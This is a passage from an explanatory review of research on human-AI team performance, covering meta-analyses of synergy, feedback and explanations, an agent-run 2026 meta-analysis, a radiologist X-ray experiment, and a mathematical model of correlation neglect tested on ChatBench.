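| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 | 1.4 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 | 0.92 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 17.14 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | 4.02 |

The Bayes factors in the table measure the evidence that each average differs from zero. A credible interval is a range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right.

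Across all the studies, there is only weak evidence that feedback goes with higher synergy (estimated difference 0.34, interval −0.01 to 0.69, Bayes factor 2.36). Almost all of the support comes from the studies in which the AI also explained its answers (difference 0.60, interval 0 to 0.94, Bayes factor 21). In the studies without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference (Bayes factor 0.59).

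Berger and colleagues propose a mechanism that would produce this pattern. An explanation gives people something to check, such as the words in a review that led the AI to classify it as positive. If they never learn the right answer, they can judge only whether the explanation sounds convincing, and wrong answers can come with convincing explanations. With feedback, they can notice, for example, that the AI tends to be wrong when it highlights a single enthusiastic phrase, and overrule it the next time that happens. Feedback might thus let people discover for themselves the kind of AI weaknesses that Cabrera and colleagues described to participants in notes.

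### Only four studies gave both

The interval around the estimate of 0.30 includes zero, and the 24 effect sizes behind it come from few studies. According to the paper's supplement, only four of the ten studies with feedback also gave explanations. The supplement also lists how many effect sizes each of the ten studies supplied, but the list appears to add up to 68 rather than 98, so it is unclear how much weight each study carried.

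One of the four is the experiment that Riedl and Weidmann later reanalyzed. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had 1,626 people judge beer reviews, judge book reviews or answer logic questions from the law school admission test. They had noticed that earlier studies reported that explanations improved human performance in situations where the AI alone would have done better still. To leave more room for synergy, they chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The AI scored 84% on the reviews, compared with 85% to 87% for people in pilot tests, and 65% on the logic questions, compared with 67% for people.

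The teams beat both people alone and the AI alone in every condition, but the explanations weren't the reason. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and people who also saw the words the answer was based on reached 88%. Explanations didn't significantly improve on showing confidence alone in any of the three tasks, and explanations a human expert picked out did no better than the AI's own. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

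All these participants learned whether they were right after every item. Those without explanations did just as well as those with them, although by Berger and colleagues' account feedback should have made the explanations useful. The comparison isn't perfect, because the group without explanations still saw how confident the AI was, and feedback may help people interpret that too. There is also a hint of learning on the book reviews, where explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could see those mistakes themselves, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants began to rely on the AI less after several of them.

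The differences in the table may also reflect how the experiments were designed. In one of the experiments with both feedback and explanations, the researchers deliberately matched the AI's performance to people's, whereas many other experiments on explanations used an AI that was far better than people. Synergy is easier to reach when the partners are evenly matched, so the first group could score higher than the second even if nobody in it learned anything. Berger and colleagues checked for confounding by adding the original meta-analysis's moderators to their model one at a time, and the effects kept the same direction in all 12 versions. But the moderator for relative performance records only which partner was better, not by how much, so it cannot adjust for the size of the gap.

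### What explanations add on average

The figure of −0.31 for explanations without feedback compares the team with its better member, so it doesn't show that explanations do harm. It would be negative for any group of studies in which the AI was much stronger than the people, whatever the AI showed them. Measuring the effect of explanations requires comparing people who saw only the AI's answer with people who saw the same answer and an explanation.

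Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled such comparisons from a set of 33 studies, all of which used classification tasks and assigned different people to each condition. ("XAI" stands for explainable AI.) People who saw an AI's answer with an explanation did considerably better than people with no AI (g = 0.52, 95% CI 0.28 to 0.76), but only slightly better than people who saw the AI's answer alone (g = 0.09, 95% CI 0.01 to 0.16).

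Even that small gain may be inflated, because the benefits were larger in studies with a high risk of bias. Haag rated each study for this risk, looking at problems such as unclear random assignment and selective reporting. The average effect was 0.28 in the high-risk studies and a nonsignificant 0.05 in the low-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect was 0.07, and its interval included zero. The kind of explanation made no significant difference, whether it showed which inputs mattered, gave similar examples or described what would have changed the AI's answer.

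Haag did not separate studies with feedback from those without. If feedback was as rare in these studies as in Lai and colleagues' survey, the near-zero average mostly describes explanations without feedback. So the large loss in Berger and colleagues' third row probably comes from that row's tasks and AI systems rather than from the explanations. Haag's result doesn't rule out that explanations help people who get feedback, since too few of the studies may have tested this.

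### Experiments that assign feedback at random

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, directly tested the effects of feedback and explanations in two experiments with 1,511 people. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. They then saw the prediction of an AI that was about 79% accurate and could revise their estimate. Some also saw a chart of the factors behind the AI's predictions, and some learned the actual outcome after each couple.

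Feedback made people move further toward the AI's prediction, by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. It reduced their errors by much less, about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.05 in the second, where chance could explain the difference. Explanations did not reduce errors, even among people who received feedback. This is the best evidence against the proposed mechanism, because people were randomly assigned to each combination of feedback and explanations.

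Feedback also made people's reactions more extreme. The share of revisions that went past the AI's prediction rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%. When the AI's advice had turned out worse than their own first guess, participants trusted it less on later couples and often went against it. Single outcomes are a poor basis for judging the AI, because a prediction of a 70% chance of a second date can be sound even if the couple doesn't have one. With only ten scored couples, participants had little opportunity to learn how good the AI was overall. Explanations might help more when people see many cases with clear-cut answers.

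Feedback had a much larger effect when the answers were clear-cut and the difference between good and bad advice was extreme. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people questions about physics, logic and probability, and then had an AI adviser argue for one of the two possible answers. The adviser had a record of being either always right or always wrong. With feedback, people adopted the accurate adviser's answer 67% of the time and the inaccurate adviser's answer 21% of the time. Without feedback, they did so 38% and 48% of the time, so they could not tell from the conversation alone which adviser was accurate.

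That result strongly supports the first half of Berger and colleagues' argument, that people need feedback to learn how reliable an AI is. But telling an adviser that is always right from one that is always wrong is much easier than spotting the occasional errors of a good one. Even the easier task was not trivial. In another experiment, the adviser gave four wrong answers in a row, and people were shown the correct answer after each. It still persuaded them 61% of the time on a fifth question, which the researchers had chosen because people were unsure of the answer.

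People may also fail to act on what they learn. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes people who don't change their opinion of the AI after feedback, people who change it too little, and people who change it but rely on the AI as before. Experience can also make the AI's help redundant. In the fact-checking experiments of *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people's unaided accuracy rose from 75% to 83% with practice, after which AI assistance no longer improved their results.

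### When the answer comes late or never

Berger and colleagues acknowledge that feedback helps only if it is accurate and timely and the task contains cues worth learning. A basketball forecaster learns the score the same night. A doctor who sends a patient home may learn years later that a scan showed an early tumor, or may never learn it because the patient has gone elsewhere. Doctors are also more likely to hear about the cases they investigated than the ones they dismissed, so the feedback they do get can mislead them about when the AI is right.

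Jones and colleagues make a similar point about everyday advice. Someone who follows an AI's suggestions for a job application and doesn't get the job cannot tell whether the advice was the reason, and some historical or personal questions never get a settled answer. People also tend to ask about things they don't know, which makes errors harder for them to notice. An employer could avoid some of these problems by training staff on past cases with known outcomes, but staff wouldn't learn about new kinds of error that appear after the AI or the cases change.

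Explanations might be easier to question in a conversation with a chatbot than in a chart or a few highlighted words. Stefan Herzog, one of the researchers behind the reanalysis, raises this possibility in Max Planck Neuroscience's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), but warns that a chatbot's answers can be wrong and so can't replace independent feedback. He adds that people who hand their thinking over to a chatbot may learn less or even lose skills they already have.

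## The 2026 update on generative AI

Few of the experiments described above involved a chatbot, and the search for the 2024 meta-analysis ended only about seven months after ChatGPT's release. In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues released a second meta-analysis, limited to generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They again found that people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

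AI agents did most of the work on this update. Their system, called AutoAnalysis, runs on a schedule so that its estimates include new papers as they appear. The figures below come from the October 26, 2026, run.

### How the agents found and read the papers

As in 2024, the researchers registered their criteria in advance. A paper had to describe an experiment in which people did a task with generative AI and report how well people did it alone. It also had to be peer-reviewed, in English, and detailed enough to calculate standard deviations. Unlike in 2024, it did not have to test the AI alone, so many experiments that only compared people with and without a chatbot qualified.

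The researchers started the process in June 2026 by searching the abstracts in two databases. They added the studies listed in twelve recent reviews, which covered fields such as education, programming, creativity and clinical medicine. This gave them 1,759 records, and the agents then worked in five steps:

1. For every paper that qualifies, a search agent looks up the papers it cites and the papers that cite it. Those that qualify become starting points for the next round. By late October the collection had grown to 15,495 records.
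2. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, checks whether each paper is peer-reviewed and screens its title and abstract. It kept 2,403.
3. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, finds a copy of each remaining paper, reads it and decides whether it qualifies. It accepted 420.
4. The same model records the average scores, standard deviations and group sizes, along with features such as the type of task. This produced 1,955 effect sizes from 451 experiments.
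5. The system pools the effect sizes with the three-level model that the researchers used in 2024.

The researchers checked 30 papers at each of the screening, full-text review and extraction stages. They describe this as a sanity check and give no agreement rates for it. Another AI agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, audited its own random sample of 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions. The screening disagreements were over borderline cases, and the full-text disagreements were over papers the agent couldn't obtain. It found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the extracted data it checked.

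Samples of 30 can rule out only frequent errors. Even if 9% of the papers contained a wrong number, a sample of 30 would have about a 6% chance of including none of them. Wrongly rejected papers are even harder to detect. The screening agent rejected 13,092 records, and if 1% of those were eligible, the meta-analysis would be missing about 130 papers, nearly a third as many as it includes. A random sample of 30 rejected records would probably contain none of them.

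The extraction audit also does not show how accurately the agent classified tasks and forms of collaboration, and the moderator analyses depend on those classifications. Macnamara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, comments on an earlier test in which eight language models extracted data from thousands of studies. The models' accuracy ranged from high to low depending on the variable.

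*AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how far such a system's results can differ from those of human researchers. In it, AI agents repeated a meta-analysis on whether messages written by language models are more persuasive than messages written by people. The agents found five of the seven studies that the human researchers had used and added three others, one of them irrelevant. Their average effect was 0.14, compared with 0.02 in the human analysis. An error of 0.12 in either direction would not change the sign of the main results from AutoAnalysis, but it could easily create or hide a difference between two groups of studies.

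### A similar result from different studies

Across 451 experiments, people with generative AI did considerably better than people without it (augmentation g = 0.53, 95% CI 0.45 to 0.61). In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, human-AI teams did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (synergy g = −0.35, 95% CI −0.52 to −0.18). The 2024 figures were 0.64 and −0.23, and both changes could be due to chance.

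The agreement is informative because the two meta-analyses share almost no studies and cover different kinds of AI. The loss also appeared with generative AI, which is evidence against blaming the 2024 result on crude classifiers that people couldn't question. The replication is not fully independent, since the same three researchers wrote both sets of criteria and used the same statistical model.

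Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes (9%) come from experiments with an AI-alone arm. The other 1,784 can measure augmentation but not synergy. The new meta-analysis includes more than five times as many papers as the 2024 one, but its estimate of synergy is based on 54 experiments, about half as many as before.

Those 54 may also be unusual. Researchers are more likely to test the AI alone when it can plausibly do the whole job, as with a medical case or an exam question, than when the task depends on a person's own goals or knowledge. The augmentation and synergy averages therefore describe different sets of experiments, not a gain and a loss for the same typical team.

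The size of the loss is also less certain than its direction. Vaccaro and colleagues flagged 8 of the 54 experiments as outliers because their results differed significantly from those predicted from the other experiments. Without these eight, the synergy estimate shrinks to −0.20 (p = 0.004), so they account for more than two fifths of the loss. Removing them lowers the augmentation estimate only from 0.53 to 0.45. In the 2024 data, removing outliers barely changed the synergy estimate, though the researchers used a stricter definition of an outlier. With or without the outliers, there is no good evidence that teams lose more with generative AI than with older systems.

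As before, effects varied widely between experiments, with an I² of 92.9% for augmentation and 93.8% for synergy. The outcomes include speed, accuracy and creative quality, all converted to the same scale, so an effect of 0.5 might mean faster work in one experiment and better work in another. An employer who wants fewer mistakes therefore learns little from an average that also includes time saved.

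### Which differences between studies hold up

The table compares the features that the researchers linked to team performance in the two meta-analyses.

| Feature | Linked in 2024 to | Linked in 2026 to |
|---|---|---|
| Which partner was better alone | Synergy and augmentation | Augmentation (p = 0.007) |
| Division of labor | Neither | Augmentation (p = 0.005) and synergy (p = 0.031) |
| AI explanations | Neither | Augmentation (p = 0.002) |
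| Crowdworkers or other participants | Neither | Augmentation (p < 0.001) |
| Decision or creation task | Synergy | Neither, in the reported results |

Vaccaro and colleagues call these tests exploratory and did not correct for the number they ran. They report results for the five features in the table and two others, the kind of data in the task and the kind of output, which makes 14 tests across two outcomes. If none of the features mattered and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result below p = 0.05 would still be about 50%. A simple correction for 14 tests requires p to be below about 0.0036. In the table, only the results for explanations and crowdworkers meet that threshold.

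Passing that threshold makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't identify the cause. Experiments in which the AI explained its answers showed more augmentation, but they may also have used better models or different tasks. Explanations added only 0.09 in Haag's meta-analysis, which isolated their effect, so most of the difference in AutoAnalysis could come from something else. Crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants, but they may also have done different tasks and had less reason to try hard.

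The finding that people gain more from an AI that is better than they are fails the correction, but it is more believable because Vaccaro and colleagues found the same thing in 2024 with different studies. Part of this association is built into the calculation, because if the people in the human-alone arm happen to do badly, both the AI's relative skill and the team's gain over people alone look larger. Still, much of the effect is probably real, since a stronger AI gives people more correct answers to use.

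Division of labor is the most interesting change, because the 2024 meta-analysis had too few such experiments to show a clear effect. The new studies with some division of labor had higher augmentation and synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues had already recommended this arrangement in 2024, before seeing the new data.

The evidence for synergy is still thin. The p-value of 0.031 is the weakest in the table and comes from at most 54 experiments, and the researchers' rules allowed a category into the analysis with as few as two. Higher synergy than in other studies can also mean a smaller loss rather than a gain over both the human and the AI alone. Researchers who carefully divide a task may also have designed the rest of the system more carefully. The result justifies experiments that randomly assign people to a divided or a shared task, as the researchers themselves recommend.

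The researchers no longer report greater synergy on creation tasks than on decision tasks, which was one of the best-known findings of 2024. In the new data, the AI alone clearly did better than people alone on decision tasks, while the two performed about equally on creation tasks. If the 2024 advantage came from people being better than the AI at creating things, it should fade once the AI catches up. The new result is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because there may be too few creation tasks with an AI-alone arm to detect a difference that still exists.

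### Small studies and weak baselines

As in 2024, the augmentation average is probably somewhat too high. Smaller experiments reported larger gains (p < 0.001), a sign of publication bias. A second method, trim-and-fill, estimates how many results are missing from the sparse side of the plot and adds mirror images of those on the other side, but here it added none. Vaccaro and colleagues say that this does not settle whether there is publication bias, and they excluded preprints and other unpublished work, some of which could have helped to settle it.

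The test for small-study effects in the synergy results gave p = 0.098. This is only weak evidence against bias, because a test with so few experiments could miss a moderate one.

Generative AI also makes the AI-alone arm harder to define. A classifier gives one answer per case, but a chatbot's score depends on the prompt, whether it may search the web and how long it may reason. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined published evaluations of language models and found that only 21% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. If an experimenter gives the AI one plain prompt while participants can ask follow-up questions, the AI-alone score will be lower than it could have been, and the team will look better by comparison. The true synergy effect would then be more negative than −0.35.

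### The age of the models

Vaccaro and colleagues do not say in the paper which AI models the participants used. Other surveys of research on language models suggest that most of the models were well out of date. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, dated the newest model tested in each of 1,845 publications, many of them medical. For publications from 2026, the median age of that model was 531 days. Among those whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after the successor's release.

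If the experiments in AutoAnalysis follow the same pattern, a typical paper published in October 2026 tested a model from about May 2025, and many earlier papers tested models from 2023 or 2024. So the agents that read the papers were almost certainly more capable than nearly all the AI systems described in them.

Requiring peer review adds to the delay but is not the main cause. Gabashvili found that the models in preprints had a median age of 218 days, compared with about 505 in journal articles. Where the submission date was known, the model was typically already 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took another 137 days. Including preprints would make AutoAnalysis more current, though many of the models would still have been superseded.

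*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found that the average delay between a model's release and a medical study of it grew from about 4 months in early 2023 to 18 months in mid-2026. The median randomized trial tested a 21-month-old model, and 62% of the trials tested a model family that its developer had discontinued. Among studies of families still in development, trials used models no older than those in other studies, although there were only 22 such trials. Experimenters could therefore shorten the delay considerably by choosing a newer model at the start or by designing the trial so that they can replace the model.

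A finding based on an old model may still hold for newer ones. Gringras and Salahshoor stress that they measured how far the tested models were behind the best available ones, and that only repeating an experiment can show whether its result would change. The 2024 and 2026 averages agree, which is some evidence that the overall pattern holds when the technology changes.

Better models would probably raise average augmentation, because a more accurate AI can give people more help. But where a person approves or overrides the AI's answers, synergy would become harder to achieve unless people also became better at choosing when to intervene. On creation tasks, where people and AI performed about equally in these experiments, newer models may already outperform people.

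## Radiologists given AI predictions

Experiments show that people often do worse than a stronger AI whose advice they can see, but averaging the results doesn't show how people go wrong when they combine that advice with what they already know. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied this with 227 professional radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. Most experiments do find this kind of improvement, called augmentation. The researchers first released the paper in 2023, and the figures here come from the August 2026 version.

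### What the radiologists saw

Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and 33 worked at VinMec, a Vietnamese healthcare system. About 60% had used AI tools in radiology before. The X-rays came from 324 past patients of Stanford's hospital system, and the participants were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read them.

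The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier that academic researchers trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and published in 2019. It estimates the probability of each of several findings from the image alone. Radiologists normally also have the patient's history, meaning the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

Every participant saw the X-ray, and the experimenters varied whether participants also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's history, both or neither. One group of 159 radiologists assessed 60 patients each, 15 under each condition. The Vietnamese group assessed the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier assessments. The other 35 assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. These repeat assessments show how the AI changed each radiologist's opinion of the same patient.

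For each finding, the radiologists estimated the probability that it was present and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital, to judge every case from the X-ray and the patient's history. A condition counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%. Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with this panel.

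### History helped and the AI did not

The researchers compared the AI with the radiologists using the area under the curve, which is the chance that the AI or radiologist rates a random patient with the finding as more likely to have it than a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the radiologists' probabilities with the AI's scored 0.88, so the radiologists' probabilities contained useful information that the AI's lacked.

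Seeing the AI's predictions reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%. But it did not significantly reduce their average error, the distance between their probability and the panel's verdict, and it made them about 4% slower. Seeing the patient's history reduced the average error by 4.0%, a little under one percentage point.

The AI predictions had almost no effect on average because they helped in some cases and hurt in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the predictions were highly confident that a finding was absent, and less accurate when the predictions were uncertain. The AI also helped radiologists who were unsure and hurt those who were already confident that a finding was absent. Altogether, 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite follow-up analyses in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy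 reliably predicted who would gain, though radiologists who judged their own accuracy realistically gained more.

The AI's lead over the radiologists depends on judging both against the panel's verdict. When the researchers used the average opinion of the other participants instead, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of the radiologists. Its predictions still did not help on average. The benefit of the history may be partly an artifact, because the panel had read the history too. Seeing it would bring participants' answers closer to the panel's even where the history was misleading.

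### The two errors

Agarwal and colleagues explain the results by comparing the radiologists with someone who combines evidence exactly as probability theory prescribes. Such a person works in log-odds. The odds of a finding are its probability divided by the probability that it is absent, so 90% corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In this form, a person can update an opinion by adding the new evidence to it. The researchers allow each part to have the wrong weight:

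$$\text{final log-odds} = b \times \text{evidence from the AI} + d \times \text{own log-odds}$$

An ideal reader has *b* = *d* = 1. In the model that fitted the data best, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved. For example, a radiologist might think a finding is 50% likely and then see an AI prediction that is nine times as likely when the finding is present as when it is absent. An ideal reader would move to 90%, but a radiologist who gives the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 would move only to 64%.

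Underweighting the AI's predictions cannot by itself explain why the AI made some readings worse. A radiologist who adjusts their assessment in the right direction but not far enough still ends up closer to the right answer, and Agarwal and colleagues prove that someone who makes only this error never makes worse decisions with the AI than without it.

The other error is correlation neglect, which means treating the AI's advice as independent evidence when it is partly based on information the person already has. (Agarwal and colleagues call their more general version "signal dependence neglect".) The radiologist's judgment and the AI's prediction are based on the same X-ray, so a shadow that makes the radiologist suspect disease will often raise the AI's estimate too. A radiologist who overlooks this can count the shadow as evidence twice.

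Radiologists can even change their minds in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and thinks there is a 40% chance of an opacity, and the AI usually gives about 50% for images like this one. If it gives only 30%, the radiologist should become less worried. But the panel judged only about 15% of the findings to be present, so a radiologist who treats the prediction as independent evidence will think 30% is high and become more worried. The radiologists did this when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%. They gave higher probabilities with the AI than without it, while an ideal reader would have given lower ones.

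The researchers sorted the readings into three groups by how a person who neglects the correlation would respond to the AI. The table shows how the radiologists' average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed when they saw the AI's predictions.

| Response of someone who neglects the correlation | Share of readings | Observed change in error | Change the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no further than an ideal reader | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.018 |
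| Right direction, but possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | +0.001 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | +0.023 |

Weighted by each group's share, the three observed changes add up to about +0.002, so the AI appeared to have no effect overall. The fitted model predicts the right direction in every group but much smaller changes than those observed, so it probably leaves out part of what the radiologists were doing. The researchers also did not preregister this part of the analysis. Still, correlation neglect explains the harm better than the alternatives they tested, including the possibility that radiologists only ever raise their estimates for fear of missing something.

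### Assigning each X-ray to a radiologist or to the AI

Because the radiologists didn't use the AI's predictions well, it may not make sense to show them the predictions in every case they read. Agarwal and colleagues therefore calculated whether each case should go to a radiologist alone, the AI alone, or a radiologist with the AI. They based the choice on the AI's prediction, a cost of $10 per reading, and a range of possible costs for a missed diagnosis. They estimated from the radiologists' recommendations that a false alarm is about half as bad as a missed diagnosis.

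For airspace opacity, the AI should decide nearly every case if a miss costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide more cases, up to 51%, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. When the AI is confident that the finding is absent, it does better alone than a radiologist who sees its prediction. Radiologists do worse when they see an uncertain prediction. The policy with the fewest costly errors does better than radiologists working alone and saves $4.90 of the $10 per case.

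If radiologists made no errors in using the AI's predictions, the best policy would be different. At a cost of $10,000 per miss, the AI alone would decide only 21% of cases, and a radiologist with the AI would read the rest. The recommendation that radiologists and the AI decide cases separately therefore depends on errors that training might correct, a possibility the researchers leave for future work.

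Selective automation means letting the AI decide some cases alone and sending the rest to people. Other researchers have tried it in fact-checking and mammography, but here it is only a calculation from readings that radiologists made under other conditions. Radiologists who knew they were getting only the uncertain cases might read them differently. The calculation also treats one finding at a time. A hospital that automated the search for opacities would still need someone to check the same X-ray for everything else, so it would save less than $4.90.

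### A model of correlation neglect

The radiology experiment cannot show what would happen with a better AI, or with one that relied on different evidence. Researchers at MIT and Northwestern University built a mathematical model to answer such questions and published it in two stages. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, February 2026) treats the benefit of AI advice as the value of the information the person didn't already have, minus a penalty for using the advice badly. Advice does harm when the penalty is larger than the value of that information.

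They illustrate why overlap matters with a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones. One flag raises a patient's chance of being ill to 6.5%. If both flag the patient and rely on separate evidence, the chance rises to 83.1%. But if the AI has read the same image in the same way as the doctor, the chance stays at 6.5%. A doctor who ignored this overlap would put the chance at 83.1% in both cases.

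In November, the same researchers extended the model to choices between two answers in Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. Each partner has some evidence, again in log-odds, and a capability τ that measures how strong that evidence tends to be. The evidence favors the right answer by τ on average, with a standard deviation of √(2τ). A partner working alone is right whenever the evidence points the right way, so

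$$\text{accuracy alone} = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\tau/2}\right)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations above its center. A τ of 0 gives 50%, a τ of 2 gives 84.1%, and accuracy approaches 100% as τ grows.

The overlap λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. At λ = 0 everything the AI contributes is new, and at λ = 1 none of it is. A person with complete correlation neglect and full trust simply adds the two signals. The sum favors the right answer by τ<sub>H</sub> + τ<sub>A</sub> on average, where H stands for the human and A for the AI, but overlap makes it less reliable because errors in the shared evidence count twice:

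$$\text{team accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_H+\tau_A}{\sqrt{2\,(\tau_H+\tau_A+2\lambda\tau_A)}}\right)$$

The table applies this formula to a person with a τ of 2, who is right 84.1% of the time when working alone. The last column shows the accuracy of someone who weights both signals optimally.

| AI alone | Overlap λ | Person who adds the signals | Person who weights them optimally |
|---|---|---|---|
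| 69.1% (τ = 0.5) | 0.2 | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| 69.1% (τ = 0.5) | 0.8 | 83.5% | 84.3% |
| 95.0% (τ ≈ 5.41) | 0.3 | 94.6% | 95.1% |

When there is little overlap, even a weak AI helps, and ignoring the correlation barely reduces accuracy. When the overlap is 0.8, the same AI makes the person slightly less accurate than they were alone. The AI with 95% accuracy raises the person's accuracy by more than ten points, but the team is still slightly less accurate than the AI alone.

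If this person double counts by adding the signals, the AI can lower their accuracy by at most about 1.4 points, however capable it is and however much the signals overlap. In this model, correlation neglect might therefore explain why AI advice fails to help, but it would not by itself cause a very large loss compared with working alone.

### Who does best

Kong and colleagues work out which of the three arrangements is the most accurate for every combination of capability and overlap. For a person who adds the signals, there are two boundaries:

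$$\tau_{\text{low}} = (2\lambda-1)\,\tau_H \qquad\qquad \tau_{\text{high}} = \frac{1+\sqrt{1+8\lambda}}{4\lambda}\,\tau_H$$

If the AI's capability is below the lower boundary, the person does best alone, because double counting does more harm than the new information does good. Between the boundaries, the team does best (synergy). Above the upper boundary, the AI does best alone, because the person gives too much weight to their own weaker evidence. When λ is at most 0.5, the lower boundary is zero or negative, so AI advice never makes the person do worse.

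For the person who is right 84.1% of the time, at an overlap of 0.2, the team outperforms both the person and the AI alone with any AI up to about 96.5% accuracy. At an overlap of 0.8, it does so only if the AI's accuracy is between about 78% and 86%. The range shrinks as overlap grows and vanishes when overlap is complete. Someone who weighted the evidence optimally would always do at least as well as the better of the two alone, so in this model any team that does worse than that does so because of how people use the advice.

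Kong and colleagues represent trust as a weight by which the person multiplies the AI's evidence. The weight is 1 for someone who simply adds the signals. Too little trust can cancel out correlation neglect. In the second row of the table, a person with a trust weight of 0.25 would reach the optimal 84.3% without knowing anything about the overlap. With the 95% accurate AI in the third row, however, the same weight would reduce the team's accuracy to 90.9%. Telling people to be skeptical of AI could therefore help when the AI is weak and its evidence overlaps with theirs, but considerably reduce accuracy when the AI is strong.

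In the study's main model, where both answers are equally likely at the start, a team cannot do worse than both partners. When it does worse than the person, it still does better than the AI, as with the 83.5% in the table. A team can do worse than both in an extension of the model where one answer is more common than the other, if the partners are about equally good and share nearly all their evidence. WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a press release about the study, goes further and warns that a team with high overlap and strong correlation neglect will do worse than either partner alone.

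### The test on ChatBench

Kong and colleagues tested the model on ChatBench, a dataset that Chang and colleagues released in 2025. In it, 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The analysis covers 315 of these workers, who first answered alone and stated their confidence, then consulted the AI and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%.

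| AI model | AI's answers | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 85.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 78.7% | 79.5% |

GPT-4o alone was more accurate than workers using it, while the difference for Llama could be due to chance. Workers treated the two models almost identically. They ended up with the right answer in 38% of the cases where GPT-4o was wrong and 33% of those where Llama was wrong. They ended up with a wrong answer in 9% of the cases where GPT-4o was right and 8% of those where Llama was right. At these rates, people improve on an AI only if it is less than about 81% accurate. GPT-4o was well above that level and Llama just below it, so the same behavior made teams less accurate than GPT-4o but about as accurate as Llama. Kong and colleagues likewise attribute about 93% of the difference in gains between the models to the AI's capability.

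The GPT-4o result depends on how the AI's performance alone is measured. The researchers excluded about a quarter of the paired answers because the AI had not made a definite choice, and they scored the AI on the answers it gave during its conversations with workers. Riedl and Weidmann found synergy with GPT-4o, apparently in data from the same study, but their comparison used a much lower score of 71% for the AI alone.

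Kong and colleagues estimate that the workers gave the AI's evidence 0.285 of the optimal weight, close to the 0.26 for the radiologists. But the two estimates are not quite comparable, because the model assumes that the AI communicates all its evidence. The radiologists saw the AI's probability, whereas the workers saw an answer and perhaps some reasoning. The researchers measured the strength of the AI's evidence by asking it each question up to 50 times and counting how often it was right, which no worker could know. Some of the workers' apparent distrust may therefore reflect a lack of information.

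A simulation supports this reading. It replaced the workers' choices with a rule that decided whose answer to keep, using only the worker's confidence and the AI's record on the question. With GPT-4o, the rule kept the AI's answer in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers, and raised the team's accuracy by 2.6 points to 87.7%. With Llama, it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The workers could read what Llama had written and judge whether it made sense, which helped more than knowing its record.

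The model also assumes that evidence follows a bell curve and that a person applies the same weights to every case, although the radiologists' results varied with how confident they and the AI were. It assumes two possible answers, while ChatBench questions have four. The accuracy formula gives 84% for GPT-4o, which is too low, and 82% for Llama, which is too high, so Kong and colleagues report only the accuracies they observed.

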